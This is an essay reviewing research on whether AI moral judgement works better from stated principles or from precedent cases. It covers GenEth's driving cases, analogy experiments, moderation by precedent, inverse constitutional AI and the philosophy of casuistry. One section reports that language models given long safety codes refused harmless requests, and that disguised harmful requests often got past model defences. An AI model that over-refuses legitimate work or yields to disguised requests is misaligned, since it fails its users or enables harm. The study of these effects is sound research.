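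In a further experiment, Dehghani and colleagues tested analogy alone with every possible selection from eight solved dilemmas. The program gave more right answers when it had more cases, mainly because it left fewer dilemmas unanswered. The share of wrong answers did not fall. It varied between 18% and 25%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Eight dilemmas in four confusable pairs

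Blass and Forbus (2015) used harder problems in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*. In one, a bomb is about to kill nine people in a restaurant, and someone can throw it onto the patio, where it will kill one guest. In another, someone can throw a guest onto the bomb, which will kill that guest and save the nine. Participants in a 2007 study generally accepted the first action and rejected the second, although the numbers are the same. One explanation is the *principle of double effect*, which permits causing harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not as the means of preventing it.

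The eight problems come from that study and form four pairs like the two about the bomb. The stories in a pair are very similar but have opposite verdicts, so the solved problem that most resembles a new one on the surface is usually the wrong one to follow. For each problem tested, three of the other seven have the same verdict and four have the opposite one. Blass and Forbus tested each problem with every possible set of solved cases drawn from the other seven, which makes 127 sets per problem and 1,016 trials in total.

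They compared four ways of using the solved cases:

- compare the new problem in detail with every solved case;
- retrieve a few solved cases and compare the problem with those;
- merge similar cases into generalisations, then retrieve from the generalisations;
- retrieve from the generalisations and the single cases together.

The program retrieves stored descriptions in two stages. It first makes a quick, rough count of what each one has in common with the new problem and keeps up to three of the best matches. It then compares each match with the new problem in detail by lining up their relations, such as which action causes a death and which death it prevents. If they line up well, the program applies the old decision to the new problem.

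The program builds a generalisation by merging a solved case with a stored one that is similar enough. If one story has a bomb and the other a trolley, the merged version has an unspecified object. The program also records how often each fact held among the merged cases, and ignores the rarer facts in later comparisons. After a few mergers, details such as a restaurant or a patio no longer affect the match.

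Retrieval from generalisations did exactly as well as detailed comparison with every solved case. With one to four solved cases, retrieval from generalisations, from single cases and from a mixture of the two did not differ reliably. With five to seven, retrieval from generalisations beat the other two. With all seven, it answered all eight problems, while retrieval from single cases answered six.

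Much of the improvement with more cases has nothing to do with the method. Blass and Forbus report that no method could answer without at least one solved case that had the same verdict as the new problem, and that all of them usually succeeded with one. Since three of the seven candidates qualify, anyone can work out how often a random set contains one:

| Solved cases in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 7 |
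|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets with at least one matching verdict | 43% | 71% | 89% | 97% | 100% |

When the set of cases was small, the program failed mostly because the set contained no suitable case. The methods could produce different results only when there was a suitable case that the program might miss.

Retrieval from single cases failed more often as the sets grew. The program had two rounds of retrieval, each returning at most three cases and often fewer. Two rounds were usually enough to look at all the cases in a set of four, but with seven solved cases the program could use both rounds on the four lookalikes and never reach a case that would have helped. Blass and Forbus expect accuracy to rise steadily with much larger libraries, so the fall to 75% may be partly due to the choice of eight problems and two rounds.

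### Why the generalisations helped

No method outperformed detailed comparison with every solved case, which used no generalisations. The individual cases therefore contained everything the program needed to reach the verdicts, and abstraction only helped it find the relevant case sooner. Unless a nurse could compare the woman with the infected foot to every patient he had ever treated, this kind of abstraction would help him a good deal, because he might otherwise think only of other patients who refused antibiotics.

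With five or six solved cases, adding the single cases back to the generalisations made retrieval worse, because superficially similar cases could again be retrieved instead of better matches. This is a reason to search the generalisations first, but the program would still need the cases to build better generalisations.

The experiment could not show whether generalisations mislead, because the program could not give a wrong answer. Each solved case came with a justification. For throwing the bomb onto the patio, the justification included the facts that the action prevents a worse outcome and that the guest's death is not the means of preventing it. To apply this justification to the case where the guest is thrown onto the bomb, the program would have to infer that his death is not a means. The description of that case already states that it is, so the program rejects the match and tries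 another. If it runs out of matches, it gives no answer.

Blass and Forbus measured how often their program matched the majority of participants. The program could fail only by giving no answer, so the test could not measure the usual danger of a generalisation, which is a confident verdict in a case it does not fit. GenEth's principle makes this mistake when it ranks staying in lane above avoiding an injury.

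They also write that the program followed the principle of double effect without being given it explicitly. This is true in that nobody wrote the principle as a rule for the program to apply. But hand-written rules had already determined whether the harm in each problem was a means, and every justification mentioned this, so the program did not have to learn that the difference between means and side effects matters.

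A generalisation in this program resembles a composite case and is not an if-then rule, which has fixed conditions and applies only when a case meets all of them. It includes facts that held in only some of its members, each with a frequency that changes whenever a new member joins. The program applies it by overall resemblance, so a new problem can match it well without sharing every fact. Blass and Forbus call the generalisations "pseudo-rules" and consider it an advantage that nobody has to extract an explicit rule from them.

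Extracting a principle would not have been hard here, because each justification was already an implication about its own case, of the form "these facts hold, therefore this choice is right". Somebody could have collected the conditions shared by all the permissible cases and stated them as a principle. The Andersons would want that last step, but the program matched the participants' verdicts without it.

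Blass and Forbus rightly call their results preliminary. All eight problems depend on a single distinction. The 1,016 trials reuse the same eight stories, so they are far from independent, and the differences are probably less reliable than the statistical tests suggest.

### How people learn moral rules from examples

People have the same trouble with retrieval as the program. Blass and Forbus draw on psychological research by Dedre Gentner and others, which found that surface similarity mostly determines which stories people remember, while structural similarity determines which they draw conclusions from. The nurse who first thought of the religious refusal, because the drug and the illness matched, made a typical mistake. Experts make it less often, which fits the idea that they store their experience more abstractly.

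The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues studied how people learn moral rules from examples. In 2016 they asked why most people think it is worse to cause a bad outcome than to allow one, although children seldom hear anyone explain the difference. Their answer uses the *size principle* from statistics: if several examples all fit both a narrow rule and a broader one, a learner should prefer the narrow rule.

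Suppose a child hears of four violations of a rule, and in each one someone put a toy on a shelf. The rule might forbid only putting toys there, or also leaving toys that are already there. If it forbade both, and both were equally common, the chance that all four examples would be of putting is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. If it forbade only putting, the chance would be 1. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 16 to 1, although nobody has said that leaving a toy on the shelf is allowed.

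Nichols and his colleagues showed adults sample violations of unfamiliar rules and asked what else the rules covered. People tended to infer a rule about actions when all the examples were actions, and a wider rule when some examples involved letting something happen. In recorded conversations, parents' corrections were nearly all about what a child had done, so a child who learns in this way would end up with rules about actions.

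GenEth generalises in the opposite direction, starting from the widest possible principle. A learner who used the size principle would hesitate to extend the six driving verdicts to a conflict between staying in lane and avoiding a collision, because none of the six cases involves that conflict. But the size principle assumes that the examples are a fair sample of what the rule covers. Anderson and Anderson chose their driving cases deliberately, so the lack of such a case shows only that they did not think to include one.

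These experiments measure how people extend a rule, not whether the rule is good. They also leave it uncertain whether people form a rule at all. Someone who only compared each new situation with the examples would give much the same answers. If an example involved putting a toy on a shelf, they would find putting a different toy there more similar to it than leaving the first toy there. Separating the two explanations would require situations that closely resemble the examples but fall outside the rule, like the pairs about the bomb.

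Blass and Forbus also cite speed as a reason to think that people judge by analogy. People often give a moral verdict almost at once and find the justification afterwards, and they can draw analogies without conscious thought. But people apply rules of grammar just as quickly, so a fast verdict is evidence only against slow, explicit deduction. The verdict could still come from either remembered cases or a practised rule.

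### Precedents against written guidelines

In a more practical experiment, people made decisions on behalf of a group, using either its guidelines or its past decisions. For *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities, who decided whether their own community would keep or remove a comment. Another 60 people rated how toxic social media posts were from 1 to 5, as others with similar experience of online abuse had done before them.

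Some participants worked from written guidelines. Others saw 15 past cases worded similarly to the new one and marked each as a precedent or as not applying. The decisions in those precedents then determined the verdict. Chen and Zhang also had a language model do both versions of the task. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using precedents instead of guidelines.

| Group | People | Language model |
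|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, raters who had seen abuse but not been its target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, raters who had been its target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

Members of the last community discuss who was in the wrong in a personal quarrel. The task was only to moderate their comments, so it did not test moral verdicts on the quarrels. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents helped less in this community because its moderators are lenient about doubtful comments.

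Accuracy here means agreement with what the group had already decided. Precedents have an advantage on that measure because they come from the same body of decisions as the answers. If moderators quietly tolerate a kind of joke that the guidelines forbid, only their past decisions will show this. The experiment therefore shows that a group's decisions are better evidence of its practice than its official rules are. It does not test rule induction, because nobody derived the guidelines from the precedents. A program that induced rules from the same past decisions would have had the same information as the precedents.

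After marking the precedents, participants also gave their own verdict, which did not have to follow the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. Chen and Zhang conclude that it matters whether precedents are binding. This conclusion is less secure than the main one, because they compared free and binding verdicts with guideline-based verdicts but not with each other. In the AmItheAsshole community the pattern reversed, and free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than guideline-based ones.

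If the conclusion holds, people were better at recognising that an old case applied than at predicting the group's decision directly. That would be useful to a moderator whose job is to follow the community's practice. In ethics, though, a person who departs from a precedent may have seen something earlier judges overlooked, and a measure of agreement would count the departure as an error.

A method that relies on precedents needs a stock of them. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to build one for AI systems, using requests for legal advice as an example. The study began with 33 questions, many from an online forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed what kind of answer each question should get and which facts would make a difference. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. The experts wanted to know,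 among other things, whether any users were children and whether the advertisers collected data too.

A language model then wrote variations on each question, changing one of these facts at a time. In the last step, members of the public correct variations that make no sense and rate possible answers, which range from a flat refusal to specific advice. This procedure produces many hypothetical changes of the kind that graders had wanted from Truth-Teller. Like GenEth, it depends on people to say which features matter.

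Feng and colleagues present this as an early attempt and as a complement to written policies. They did not test whether a system gives better answers with a repository than with a policy.

### Safety rules and illustrative cases in language models

Other researchers have compared how the two kinds of instruction affect compliance in language models. OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment*, a method in which a model learns to reason about a detailed safety policy before it answers. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, suspected that long lists of rules make weaker models rigid. For example, a rule against helping with cyberattacks might lead a model to refuse to help a teacher who wants students to practise on a website built for the purpose.

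In one study, researchers gave three openly available models from 2024 either a long safety code covering twelve kinds of harm or a short code with illustrative cases. They counted how often each model complied with requests it should have refused.

| Model | No instructions | Long code | Short code with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.64% | 2.56% | 0.32% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 1.28% | 0.64% | 0.00% |
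| Deepthought-8B | 6.22% | 1.61% | 0.32% |

The short code with cases did best in every row, but some of the percentages represent only a few requests. Of the benchmark's 313 harmful requests, LLaMA-3-8B complied with eight under the long code, one under the short code with cases, and two with no instructions. When the researchers disguised the requests to get past the models' defences, compliance was much higher throughout, and the short code with cases again did better than the long code for all three models. For the two LLaMA models, however, either set of instructions usually led to more compliance than no instructions.

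A model can also fail by refusing too much. Jin and colleagues report that the long code made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. They suggest that it made the models focus on alarming words, such as "eliminate" when a manager asks how to eliminate jobs at a company.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the cases, because the models that received cases also received much shorter rules. These models only had to reflect on social norms and the law, whereas models given the long code had to cite the relevant passages of the policy. A small model may do better with the short code simply because it has less to read and fewer formalities to follow. Separating these effects would have required at least one more group of trials, with the short code and no cases. A fourth group, with the long code and cases, would have shown whether cases help a model that already has detailed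 rules.

Jin and colleagues also trained two of the models on written examples of reasoning. LLaMA-3-8B complied with 1.79% of the harmful requests after training on reasoning from detailed codes, and with 0.28% after training on reasoning prompted by a short code and cases. For Deepthought-8B, the figures were 2.88% and 0.28%. Jin and colleagues report that the models trained with cases were also more helpful than those trained with detailed codes.

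Part of this difference may come from what the training examples contained. One request in the training data is about where to hide a camera from a roommate. The example produced with the code includes an explanation of which privacy rule applies, while the one produced with cases is a refusal without reasoning. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such bare refusals remained in the data. They also found that training only on bare refusals reduced harmful compliance to zero but made the models refuse many harmless requests. A milder form of the same effect would explain why training with cases reduced the share of harmless requests that LLaMA-3-8B answered from 88.0% to 85.2%.

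Their final method, *case-augmented deliberative alignment*, corrects this with rewards. The model loses a point for complying with a harmful request, gets nothing for a bare refusal, and gains a point for a refusal with any reasoning. The share of harmless requests answered rose to 89.1%, slightly above its starting level, and harmful compliance fell further. But the model gains the point even if its reasoning has nothing to do with a case, and the researchers did not train a matching model with codes. The improvement may therefore come more from the rewards than from the cases.

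All these figures measure compliance with a policy. The benchmarks specify in advance which requests a model should refuse, and another language model judges whether it refused them. A model that faithfully followed a bad policy would score just as well.

### Turning preferences into written principles

*Inverse constitutional AI* is the nearest thing to the Andersons' project in current work on language models. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and use it to train a model. The inverse method starts from choices people have already made between pairs of answers and looks for the principles behind them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a procedure in which a language model proposes principles that might explain the choices. The program groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, then tests those and discards the ones that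 do badly. The aim is a constitution of limited length from which a language model can reconstruct as many of the original choices as possible.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested how well constitutions, which are lists of principles drawn from people's choices, can reconstruct other choices people made. It used six language models and three collections of choices, mostly about which answer was more useful or better written, with some on social and moral subjects. Constitutions of up to 30 principles reconstructed about 60% to 65% of the choices that were not used to find the principles, compared with 50% for guessing.

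Clifford and colleagues also found that a constitution alone does not determine which principle should take priority when two conflict, as when one favours the more concise answer and another the more thorough one. They therefore applied the same principles in several ways, and also tried a refined set in which they had removed weak principles and reworded doubtful ones.

| How the principles produce a verdict | Original principles | Refined principles |
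|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Each principle votes and the majority wins | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| A decision tree learned from the votes | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the constitution's original principles, the language model gave the same verdict as the majority vote only 73% of the time, and refining the principles raised this to 78%. In the Andersons' terms, the constitution lists the relevant features but not the relations between them, so whoever applies it has to supply those relations. Ross's list of duties and Beauchamp and Childress's four principles have the same gap. When a language model fills it, part of the model's success may come from its own preferences, which are not on the list.

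The wording of the principles also leaves room for disagreement, which is the problem of open texture that McLaren raised about codes of engineering ethics. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured only about 73% of the time. A single model that judged the same comparisons twice gave the same result about 81% of the time, so noise explains some of the disagreement but not all of it.

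The majority vote with the original principles also overfitted. It matched 69.5% of the choices used to select the principles, but 60.7% of the new ones. The gap was smaller with the refined principles (70.2% and 64.6%).

Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to represent a majority vote among *d* principles exactly, where *d* is odd. For 31 principles, that is at least 32,768 end points, even though "go with the majority" is short and easy to follow. GenEth's clauses have a similar weakness. The principle that an action is preferable if it does better on at least three of the five driving duties would need ten clauses, one for each set of three duties. Failure to find a short principle in one format therefore does not show that no short principle exists.

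No published study seems to have compared extracted principles with retrieved cases on moral judgements, although the materials for one exist. Researchers could take a large set of judged moral cases and give one model 30 principles extracted from it, a second model the 30 cases most similar to each new problem, and a third model both. The instructions would have to be about equally long, unlike those in the experiment with safety codes. Some of the new problems should come in pairs that look alike but need opposite verdicts, and the models should be able to give a wrong answer as well as no answer, so that overbroad principles and misleading precedents would both lower the models' scores.

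## Justifying, agreeing on and correcting a verdict

People want a method of judgement to give the expected answer, but they also want it to help them explain a verdict to someone who dislikes it, agree on a verdict when their outlooks differ, and find mistakes. Two methods could score equally well in a test and still differ in how much they help with these tasks.

### Explaining a verdict to a driver

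Suppose a driver is slightly over the speed limit when her car takes control, and she asks the manufacturer why. If the car copied the verdict of a stored case, the manufacturer can only describe another driver's case and say that taking control was right there. She will reply that her situation was different, and the manufacturer then has to defend the comparison.

If the car used GenEth's principle, the manufacturer can point to the clause on speeding. Taking control satisfied this clause because it scored at least 1 better on keeping to the limit and at most 1 worse on preventing harm. The driver learns which considerations decided the matter and that respect for her autonomy could not have changed the result, which she may well dislike.

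She can still ask why anyone should accept the clause. Anderson and Anderson's answer is "case-supported principle-based behavior". GenEth links each clause to the cases that satisfy it, so a person can find those cases, check where they came from, and offer them as "justification for a system's action by analogy". In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson likewise use the clause to explain why the machine chose an action, and the cases and their origin to support the choice.

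For this driver, the trace leads to Case 5, in which the driver was far over the limit for no apparent reason. This driver has a good objection, which is that she was barely over it. She could not have found that objection in the clause, because it treats the two drivers alike.

In other situations people have less to object to in the trace. Anderson and Anderson imagine a care-home robot that twice reminds a resident to take his medicine. He ignores the reminders, and the robot tells a nurse because a doctor has warned that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine. If he complains, the trace would show the clause about harm. One of the cases behind that clause would involve a patient who will be harmed by missing the medicine, which is almost the same as his own situation.

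This arrangement relies on cases for some of the justification, which is hard to avoid because nobody argued for the clause on speeding from first principles. The program adopted the clause because it fits the ethicists' verdicts, so a person who rejects the verdict on Case 5 has little other reason to accept the clause.

The clause still adds to a bare precedent by stating how the old case and the new one are alike. That similarity can be the wrong one. For example, the clause that ranks staying in lane above avoiding an injury links back to Case 2, where the driver was weaving on an empty road. A reader who follows the link will see that this case cannot justify running somebody over.

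### Eleven commissioners

Cases may also be easier to agree on than principles. The best-known evidence comes from the US National Commission that wrote the Belmont Report. In the mid-1970s its eleven members, five scientists and six lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists, had to recommend when researchers could use public money for experiments on people, including young children and prisoners. In *Equity and Principles*, Toulmin (1982) describes his years working with them. Many onlookers expected the members to quarrel endlessly.

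In almost every case the members came close to agreement, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. They never divided into scientists and non-scientists. But when they explained the principles behind their recommendations, the Catholics gave Catholic principles and the humanists gave humanist ones. Toulmin noticed that they were surer of their recommendations about five-year-olds than of any of these principles. He came to suspect that the principles gave the recommendations no extra support and mainly connected them with each member's other beliefs. He and Jonsen, who also took part, later drew on this experience in their defence of casuistry.

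This account of the commission comes from one participant and covers only one committee. In a 1990 review of Jonsen and Toulmin's *The Abuse of Casuistry*, published under the same title, Gaffney complains that readers can hardly tell from the book what went on in the commission. He adds that Jonsen and Toulmin give no reason to think the consensus was correct. People who discuss a subject together for years may converge partly because they are used to one another.

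The commission also published the Belmont Report, which the US National Academies describe as setting out the general moral principles on which its recommendations rested. According to Beauchamp, respect for persons applies to informed consent, beneficence to weighing risks against benefits, and justice to choosing the subjects. The members disagreed about why anyone should respect persons. A rule like GenEth's is closer to the commission's recommendations than to Catholic or humanist doctrine, so Toulmin's account gives little reason to expect disagreement about it. The Andersons rely on similar agreement, since a Kantian and a utilitarian can both tell the program that the car should brake for a pedestrian.

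In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls results like the commission's *incompletely theorised agreements*. People who reach one agree on an outcome and on a modest reason for it, but not on a deeper theory. For example, three people may want to protect an endangered species, one because she believes in duties to nature, another because he wants stable ecosystems, and the third because the species might yield a medicine.

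Judges have many cases and little time, and they have to keep working together. Sunstein therefore favours deciding each case at the lowest level of abstraction that will settle it. He thinks this also shows respect, because it avoids unnecessary attacks on colleagues' deepest commitments.

Sunstein regards rules as another way of agreeing without a theory, so this is not an argument for cases over rules. People can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and accept that it applies to Jones, without having much of a theory of punishment. He also describes agreement on a general principle that leaves particular cases in dispute, as when people agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.

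### The case after the agreement

People who agree on a verdict in one case may disagree on the next. Suppose two commissioners approve a study in which researchers take a little blood from five-year-olds. One approves because the parents consent, and the other because the risk is tiny. The next study also has the parents' consent but is riskier. The commissioners now disagree, and they can't settle the matter by pointing to their earlier decision because they never agreed on the reason for it. If they reject the second study, its researchers can fairly ask how it differs from the first, since people expect a committee to treat similar cases the same way and to be able to explain what makes them similar.

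A modest reason often meets this demand. The hospital committee that told Nora about her cancer gave her request as its reason, which was enough to decide some later cases without a theory of autonomy. The two commissioners could likewise have recorded that they required both consent and low risk, even if each privately cared about only one.

Toulmin doubts that judges always need to give reasons. In early Rome, priests called pontiffs acted as judges and did not have to cite a rule or any other reason. He thinks this worked because Rome was a small town with shared traditions, and its citizens trusted the pontiffs. As the city grew, junior judges who lacked that trust took on many of the cases. Law schools needed something to teach and the empire's officials needed something to administer, so rules multiplied.

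Toulmin thought that modern societies rely too much on rules, and he gave an example. A disabled woman's social security payments did not cover her rent and food, so she ran a small telephone answering service from her bed. The local office reduced her benefits and ordered her to repay some of the money, and she later took her own life. A television reporter said there should be a rule to prevent this kind of thing. Toulmin found it telling that the reporter did not ask for officials to be given discretion to bend the existing rules.

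But the reporter had a point. A kind official might have spared this woman, but the next claimant might meet a harsh one and have nothing to appeal to. A stated exception for small earnings spent on rent and food would protect both. Toulmin's own account of early Rome explains why people want such exceptions in writing. Citizens there trusted their pontiffs, and few claimants today trust a benefits office that much.

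### Pascal's charge

Pascal accused the Jesuits of abusing this kind of discretion. In the *Provincial Letters*, he says they taught that a person could safely follow an opinion if even one serious theologian had defended it. With enough theologians in print, a confessor could nearly always find a lenient one. Pascal mocks the advice that a gentleman challenged to a duel may go to the appointed field, provided he intends only to take a walk and to defend himself if attacked. Nobody disputes that a man may defend himself against an attacker on the road, but a confessor who reasoned by small steps from that case could end up allowing almost exactly the duel that the Church forbade.

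Beauchamp blames this weakness for the decline of casuistry after 1650, when it became clear that rival casuists could easily justify opposite conclusions. Jonsen and Toulmin allow that Pascal may have been attacking only bad casuistry. Gaffney finds this inconsistent with their later claim that Pascal rejected the method altogether.

Replacing the cases with rules would not have stopped the duellist, because "You may defend yourself if somebody attacks you" is already a rule, and a sound one. He cheated by describing a duel as a walk, and somebody could cheat with GenEth's principle in the same way by scoring a serious harm as 0. But once the judge has scored the case, he cannot choose the verdict as well, at least where the principle favours only one action.

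Precedents can preserve bias even when everybody is honest. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer on why the commission that wrote the US federal sentencing guidelines relied on past practice. Breyer said there were good arguments on both sides, and that if people ranked crimes by how much punishment they deserve, their lists would not match. Past practice gave the commission something to agree on. But if earlier judges had been too harsh on some group of offenders, guidelines based on their sentences would repeat the harshness.

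### One wrong verdict

The driving cases show how far the effects of a single bad verdict can spread. The calculations below, like the earlier ones about these cases, do not come from any published paper. Suppose the ethicist who judged Case 5 was a keen driver and wanted the car to leave the reckless driver alone. The differentials would then be (0, 0, 2, −4, 0), in the usual order of collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm. The program would not report a contradiction, because this verdict is consistent with the other five. It even seems to fit in well, since the verdicts in Cases 1 and 3 follow from it a fortiori.

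GenEth's clause on speeding now has to go, because it favours taking control in Case 5. The last clause has to lose its condition on speed so that it covers leaving the driver alone. This gives a principle with four clauses, any one of which is enough:

- lane ≥ 1;
- collision ≥ 1;
- harm ≥ 1;
- lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1.

The four clauses cover all six cases and none of their mirror images. A car that followed them would also leave alone a driver slightly over the limit, whom it would have stopped under the original principle. Of the 9,112 possible comparisons on GenEth's scales, 517, or about 6%, now have a different answer. The favoured action is reversed in 3 of them, 237 that were decided are now open, and 277 that were open are now decided. If someone used the six cases only for a fortiori reasoning, the same mistake would change 289 answers, or about 3%.

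The error therefore spreads further through the principle, but it is also easier to see there. Keeping to the speed limit is one of the five duties, but none of the four clauses mentions it. An engineer who reads the clauses will notice that it is missing and can look up the cases behind the last clause, Cases 1, 3 and 5. In Case 1 the two actions do not differ on speed, and the clause on harm already covers Case 3, so Case 5 must have removed the condition on speed.

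She might have noticed the odd verdict by reading six cases, but probably not by reading six hundred, and with that many she could not easily have noticed that speeding never decided a case. A principle makes only some mistakes this visible, however, since a missing duty stands out much more than an overly broad clause such as "lane ≥ 1".

Once the engineer has corrected the verdict, she can run the program again and replace the whole principle. A case-based system that retains its decisions takes more work to correct, because every decision to leave a driver alone based on Case 5 has also become a precedent, and someone has to find them all.

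### Jan and Marius

GenEth checks only whether verdicts with the same scores conflict, and whether some set of clauses fits them all. People also use a looser test of consistency, which the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call *moral consistency reasoning*. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, retells their example from occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door. The mother believed they had to hand him over, because the Nazis would murder the whole family if they discovered the rescue. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's place. The family saw no morally relevant difference between the two cases and decided to help Jan.

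Someone who reasons like this notices that she reacts differently to two cases that seem alike. She looks for a difference between the cases that would justify the different reactions, and checks whether it seems to matter. If it does not, she gives up the reaction she finds harder to defend. If she thinks of another possible difference, she tests it with a new case.

Peter Singer's argument about famine follows this pattern. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins their clothes, but many also think they may buy luxuries with money that could feed a starving child abroad. A reader might answer that plenty of other people could help the starving child. Singer then imagines idle bystanders at the pond and asks whether the duty to save the drowning child has disappeared.

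This method could catch the bad verdict on speeding. In Case 2, the car takes over from a driver who is weaving with nothing ahead to avoid. An ethicist who would let the reckless speeder keep control has to explain why speeding for no reason deserves more respect than weaving for no reason. GenEth cannot detect this tension because it treats lane-keeping and speed as separate duties.

It is a weaker answer to Pascal, because a confessor who wants to spare a rich penitent can keep proposing new differences, and will have to apply them to poor penitents only if somebody insists. Bias can also affect which cases seem alike. Paulo points out that Jan was a fellow Norwegian, and the comparison with Marius might have failed if the family had seen Jan as an outsider. He replies that the family could then have asked whether it was right to treat an outsider differently. But they would have answered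 from reactions that might contain the same bias.

Paulo accepts the method as a largely correct account of reasoning about similar cases, but thinks it covers too little. Moral problems usually arise one at a time, so people have to remember or invent a second case before they can use the method. They can then use it to decide which verdict to give up, but not to decide what to do. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre, for example, had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. He had no inconsistency to remove, because both aims were good and they were not alike.

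Paulo therefore adds rules. In his version, people draw a tentative rule from each case they decide, apply it directly when a later case clearly falls under it, and narrow it by distinguishing when a new case makes that necessary. They use moral consistency reasoning to check whether two cases are alike. From Jan's case they might conclude that a family may put itself at risk to help someone in unprovoked danger, if it has a considerable chance of succeeding without sacrificing itself. This is close to the Andersons' combination of clauses and cases, except that people make and revise the rules themselves. It helps Sartre's student less, because Paulo admits that the limits on distinguishing only reduce the range of answers, so the student would still have to choose.

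### Revising cases and principles together

In the method that John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*, principles and verdicts can each be used to correct the other. Beauchamp uses this method to specify his own principles. On his account, people begin with their *considered judgements*, the convictions they hold most confidently and believe to be least biased, such as that racial discrimination is wrong. They then look for principles that fit these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they may revise either one, and they continue until all their principles and judgements fit together. Arras contrasts this kind of two-way adjustment with the view that principles entirely determine verdicts and the view that principles only summarise them.

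The engineer who noticed the missing speed limit reasoned this way when she used her general conviction that speeding matters to question a particular verdict. Pascal's readers could do the same with the duel. They were surer that duelling was wrong than that walking to the field was innocent, so they had good reason to reject the argument before they found the faulty step.

But people can also make everything fit and still be wrong. Suppose somebody asks the keen driver why he would stop the weaving driver and not the speeding one, and he responds by changing his verdict on Case 2, so that the car leaves both of them alone. Two clauses now cover all six cases and none of their mirror images:

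- harm ≥ 1;
- autonomy ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1.

In ordinary language, the principle is that the car should prevent injuries and otherwise leave drivers alone. It is shorter than GenEth's and fits every verdict he has given, and some motorists would sincerely endorse it.

He may still have to reconsider how he described the cases. The Andersons' duty about harm covers only imminent harm, so driving far over the limit scores 0 on it. Yet speed limits exist in large part because speeding endangers other people. If he counted that danger as harm, with 1 for taking control and −1 for leaving the driver alone, the differentials for taking control in Case 5 would be (0, 0, −2, 4, 2). His first clause would then favour taking control. So would the precedent of the driver about to hit a pedestrian, where taking control had the same differentials for harm and autonomy but no gain on the speed limit.
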